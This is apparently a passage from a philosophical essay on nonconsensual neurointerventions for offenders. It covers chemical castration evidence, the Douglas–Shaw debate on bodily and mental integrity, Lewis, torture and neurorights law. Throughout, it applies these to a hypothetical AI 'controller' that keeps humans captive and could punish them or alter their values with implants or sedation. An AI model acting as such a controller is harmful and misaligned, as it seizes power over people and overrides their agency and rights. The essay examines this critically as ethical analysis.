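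### Hormone drugs for sex offenders

Some authorities already give certain sex offenders drugs that lower testosterone and reduce sexual desire, often called chemical castration. *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights* (Shaw, 2022) describes how some jurisdictions offer the drugs as voluntary treatment, while others make them a condition of parole or trade them for early release. California authorises one such drug for certain offenders whose victims were under thirteen. A man who takes these drugs may also lose his desire for his adult partner, and long-term use can thin his bones. British courts can oblige addicted offenders to take opioid substitutes, according to *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’*.

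It is unclear how well the hormone drugs prevent further crimes. A 2015 review by Omer Khan and colleagues found only seven controlled trials of drugs for sex offenders, with 138 participants in total. Most of the trials were more than twenty years old. In one, three of 15 men who took a hormone drug and had therapy reoffended, compared with six of 12 who had only therapy. Groups this small can easily differ by that much through chance. The trial also assigned five men to the drug alone, and all five dropped out immediately, although a court had ordered their treatment.

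Larger studies have had more favourable results. Friedrich Lösel and Martin Schmucker pooled many of them in 2005 and found that hormone drugs had better results than psychological therapy. But men on the drugs usually have therapy as well, and those who keep taking them despite the side effects may be unusually determined not to reoffend. Therapy alone can also fail. In an English prison programme, 10% of the men who took part later committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of similar men who did not take part.

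### Prison without consent, but not an injection

Most supporters and most opponents of these drugs have agreed that an offender must consent to them. They disagree about whether consent counts when the alternative is more time in prison. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, questioned whether consent is necessary. Governments imprison people without their consent, and Douglas asked why a serious crime can make someone liable to imprisonment but not to an injection of a safe drug.

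He imagined a humane prison, so that the horrors of real ones would not distort the comparison. Its inmates cannot leave or choose freely whom they meet, but they are as safe as people outside. The obvious reply is that an injection violates bodily integrity, the right against interference with one's body. But people also have a right to move freely, and anyone who accepts imprisonment must think that a serious crime weakens that right. Anyone who makes the reply therefore has to show that such a crime can leave the right to bodily integrity intact.

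Douglas could find no good argument that altering a mind wrongs a person more than hurting them. Suppose two women, Jill and Jane, each carry a dangerous strain of Ebola. The only way to stop Jill from infecting others is to quarantine her for three months, and the only way to stop Jane is to inject her with a drug that makes her non-infectious but does not cure her. Both refuse. Douglas did not think it clear that it would take a greater danger to the public to justify injecting Jane than to justify confining Jill. An injection is also usually less harmful than prison, which damages relationships and rules out most careers. Prison can also affect the mind without engaging the prisoner's reason. Shaw quotes a report that prisoners did worse on tests of attention and impulse control after three months in prison, perhaps because their surroundings were so dull.

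Shaw (2016), in *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, replied with the case of Joe, who sometimes loses consciousness while driving. The authorities can ban him from driving, which would cut him off from his friends, or forcibly inject him with a drug that prevents blackouts while he drives. The ban seems better. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, agreed, but doubted that a driving ban violates anyone's right to free movement, whereas imprisoning an innocent person clearly would.

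Douglas also stressed that his argument concerned only interference with the body. He noted that weak current applied through the scalp may invade the body about as little as switching on a light to wake someone. As methods become gentler on the body, the case against them has to depend on what they do to the mind.

### A right over one's own mind

In his 2014 article, Douglas suggested that the best reply to him might be a right to mental integrity, a right against certain kinds of interference with the mind. Bublitz and Merkel, according to Douglas and Forsberg, proposed a similar legal right that year. Their right to mental self-determination would protect people from severe mental interference by governments and by one another. They thought direct interventions were harder to justify than influences that people perceive and can resist.

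Douglas has since defended a right of this kind in *Protecting Minds*. The right protects against some influences that change a mind through a process that doesn't respond to the reasons for and against the change. An electrode that makes someone love repairing pumps is a clear example, because it would work just as well if the pumps were useless. Threats are usually different, since a captive who learns that a threat is empty can stop obeying. But repeated pain can condition people to cringe or comply even when they know they are safe. A controller that used pain for years might therefore violate the same right.

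Shaw compares altering a mind with inflicting pain more directly than anyone else in this debate. She argues that forcibly injecting an offender with a mind-altering drug is disrespectful in a way that even a moderate flogging in private is not. The flogging "engages the offender's agency as it is", by giving him a reason not to reoffend or responding to a choice he made. The injection implies that his motives are so defective that somebody has to re-engineer them. She adds that many people found the Soviet Union's forced psychiatric treatment of dissidents more sinister than imprisonment, because the treatment showed contempt for them as agents.

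Douglas answered that some offenders' motives may really be that defective, and that excluding people from society could be just as insulting. De Marco and Douglas (2021) add in *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives* that a message is disrespectful only if it misrepresents the offender. If a court held a fair trial, allowed appeals, tried other kinds of rehabilitation first and let the offender influence the choice of drug, it would be hard to say that the court had treated the offender's views as worthless. This is a reasonable defence of a careful court, but the respect comes from the trial and the discussion, and a controller could use the same drug without either.

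Another objection concerns intention. A court that orders a brain intervention intends to change the offender's mind, whereas prison usually damages minds as a side effect. David Birks and Alena Buyx argue that this makes the intervention harder to justify when the damage is equally severe. Shaw doubts that the difference matters so much. Even if it does, it would not favour threatening people with pain, because whoever makes the threat intends to frighten them.

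There is a little evidence about what people prefer. Shaw cites a study of psychiatric patients who had been forcibly controlled, most of whom preferred seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication, even after they had recovered. Douglas replies that these were Swiss patients in hospital in 1981, when the drugs were typically less safe, and that seclusion took less freedom from them than prison takes from a free person, because they were already confined. Their confinement makes them a better guide to kept humans than to offenders, but the study did not compare medication with pain.

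### Treatment without an end

C. S. Lewis attacked compulsory treatment for crime in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949). He argued that a sentence can be just only if the offender deserves it, and that desert also limits the sentence. A thief who deserves two years in prison should go free after two years, but treatment ends only when the experts say it has worked. Nobody can object that the treatment is out of proportion to the crime, because nobody claims that the offender deserves it. Lewis warned that rulers could then call any inconvenient belief a disease, including Christianity. He thought it might be better to live under robber barons, whose greed might eventually be satisfied, than under people who "torment us for our own good" with a clear conscience.

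An article in Public Discourse (2017) gives the real example of American laws that let states confine sex offenders indefinitely on expert advice rather than as deserved punishment. By 2015, one such programme, in Minnesota, had run for about twenty years and held more than 700 people, but had never fully discharged anyone.

Lewis's argument supports limiting what is done to people more than it supports using pain. A life sentence has no fixed end either, and a law could limit how long treatment lasts. Lewis warned that people who punish only to deter do not need their victims to be guilty. A controller that punished every failed task, including accidents, would punish without regard to guilt. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" resemble Lewis's well-meaning tormentors, while Mink is closer to a robber baron. But Mink would never have enough conversations, so its captives could not hope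 to see its greed satisfied.

### Torture and medicine

The most common reason for thinking direct control is worse than a threat is that a threat leaves people able to judge what is happening and resist it, which is often true. The threatened captive can hate the controller and plan an escape. The willing servant may reason just as well about pumps, but the controller has changed the desires the servant would need in order to object.

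Severe torture differs from an ordinary threat because someone in extreme pain may be unable to weigh their options. In 2004, Charles Morgan and colleagues reported on more than 500 American military personnel whom trainers had interrogated in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. In live line-ups, about 30% correctly identified an interrogator who had physically confronted them, compared with about 62% for one who had not. The study tested face recognition rather than decision-making, but the participants knew they were in a training exercise, and real torture would probably impair them more.

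The philosopher David Sussman argues that torture also turns victims against themselves, because their own pain and fear push them to give in, and giving in can feel like their own act. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, torture leads the hero to love the ruler he had opposed. The novel illustrates why someone who considers pain a lesser wrong than altering a mind cannot assume that the victim's judgement will survive the pain, though as fiction it is not evidence that this happens.

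Medication can also help people reason and act on their own decisions. Shaw points out that treating a severe mental illness by force may restore someone's ability to reason, and may therefore respect their autonomy more than detaining them untreated would. A drug that weakened an addict's craving could help them do what they had already decided to do. A calming drug might help a captive frozen by panic think more clearly and resist more effectively. Refusal still matters, however. *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’* argues that a treatment imposed on an offender without consent must at least benefit that offender.

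How wrong it is to control someone depends less on whether the method is pain or a drug than on whether the victim can afterwards judge what was done and refuse more of it. By this standard, an ordinary threat is less wrong than an implant that makes people love their work, and a short course of medication for panic is less wrong than torture. Severe torture is harder to compare with a permanent change to someone's values. A survivor of torture may recover enough to condemn it, while a person with new values may never object. But torture also causes agony, and someone forced to choose might reasonably accept new values to avoid it.

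### What the law protects

Human rights law bans torture outright, but its protection against painless changes to the mind is less certain. In *The Right to Personal Integrity*, Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) have no doubt that implanting electrodes to control a person's brain without valid consent would be inhuman or degrading treatment, which the law also forbids without exception. Stimulation through the scalp would probably not be severe enough by itself to qualify. The European Court of Human Rights has described degrading treatment as causing fear, anguish or inferiority "capable of breaking an individual's moral and physical resistance". A drug that removed the wish to resist without causing these feelings would not fit that description.

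Corporal punishment might still violate human dignity. In 1978 the same court ruled against the birching of a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man. He had no severe or lasting injuries, but the court held that the authorities had treated him as an object in their power. Authorities can evidently treat someone as an object when they use corporal punishment, even if, as Shaw says, it appeals to the person's reason.

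The right to respect for private life is broader but weaker. Taking a saliva sample by force interferes with it, but a government can justify this if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Ligthart and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this right would protect someone whose mood another person had secretly improved with antidepressants. Freedom of thought is absolute, but scholars disagree about whether it covers only important convictions or every thought, including trivial ones such as which socks to wear. Empathy and impulse control may not count as thoughts on either view, so a controller that changed only moods and urges might not violate this right.

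Some governments have passed laws about brain technology. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and information taken from it. Two years later, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought.

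The Chilean ruling and the American laws deal with who may collect and keep brain data, which is a different problem from changing what someone wants. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, advises lawyers to find out what existing human rights protect before creating new ones. That is sensible where courts can enforce those rights, but a controller that nobody could overrule could ignore both old and new rights.

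### People who have committed no offence

Douglas's argument about prison does not apply to kept humans. It depends on the claim that a serious crime weakens some of the offender's rights, and kept humans have committed no crime. The controller already wrongs them by confining them, so it cannot use the confinement to justify an injection.

A controller might instead compare its captives to Jane, whose injection protects other people from a deadly virus. Pugh and Douglas (2016), in *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, note that it sometimes seems permissible to treat competent people without consent to control an infectious disease. These people need not have done anything wrong. An AI controller could likewise say that humans are dangerous because they might build a rival AI. But treating the captives would protect the controller's power over them rather than other people's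 lives.

Courts may be unfit to use these methods even when they hold fair trials and allow appeals, and kept humans would have neither. In *Neurointerventions Crime and Punishment*, Ryberg concluded in 2019 that many of the objections in principle are premature, but that authorities should not adopt the treatments while criminal justice systems work as they do now. *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent* similarly doubts that the usual arguments for consent clearly apply to brain interventions, but suggests that the actual use of chemical castration may be a good reason to require consent. An AI might make fewer mistakes than a court, but its captives would have no way to correct them.

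Douglas also accepts limits on what a court may do to an offender. Gulzaar Barn imagined a drug that would make released offenders sleep from six in the evening until six in the morning, to keep them away from gangs and drugs. Douglas considers this an especially troubling kind of interference because it prevents people from exercising their agency. A controller that kept its captives permanently sedated would do the same thing all day and night, to people who had done nothing to deserve it.

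Shaw favours offering prisoners a choice between prison and treatment where possible, and *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that offenders have a moral right to such an offer. A controller could similarly let its captives choose between an implant and the whip. A captive's agreement to the implant would not excuse the controller, because the alternative is a punishment the controller has no right to inflict, whereas an offender who refuses treatment returns to a sentence that may be just. The choice could still be worth having, because people differ on whether they would rather endure pain or let the controller change what they value.
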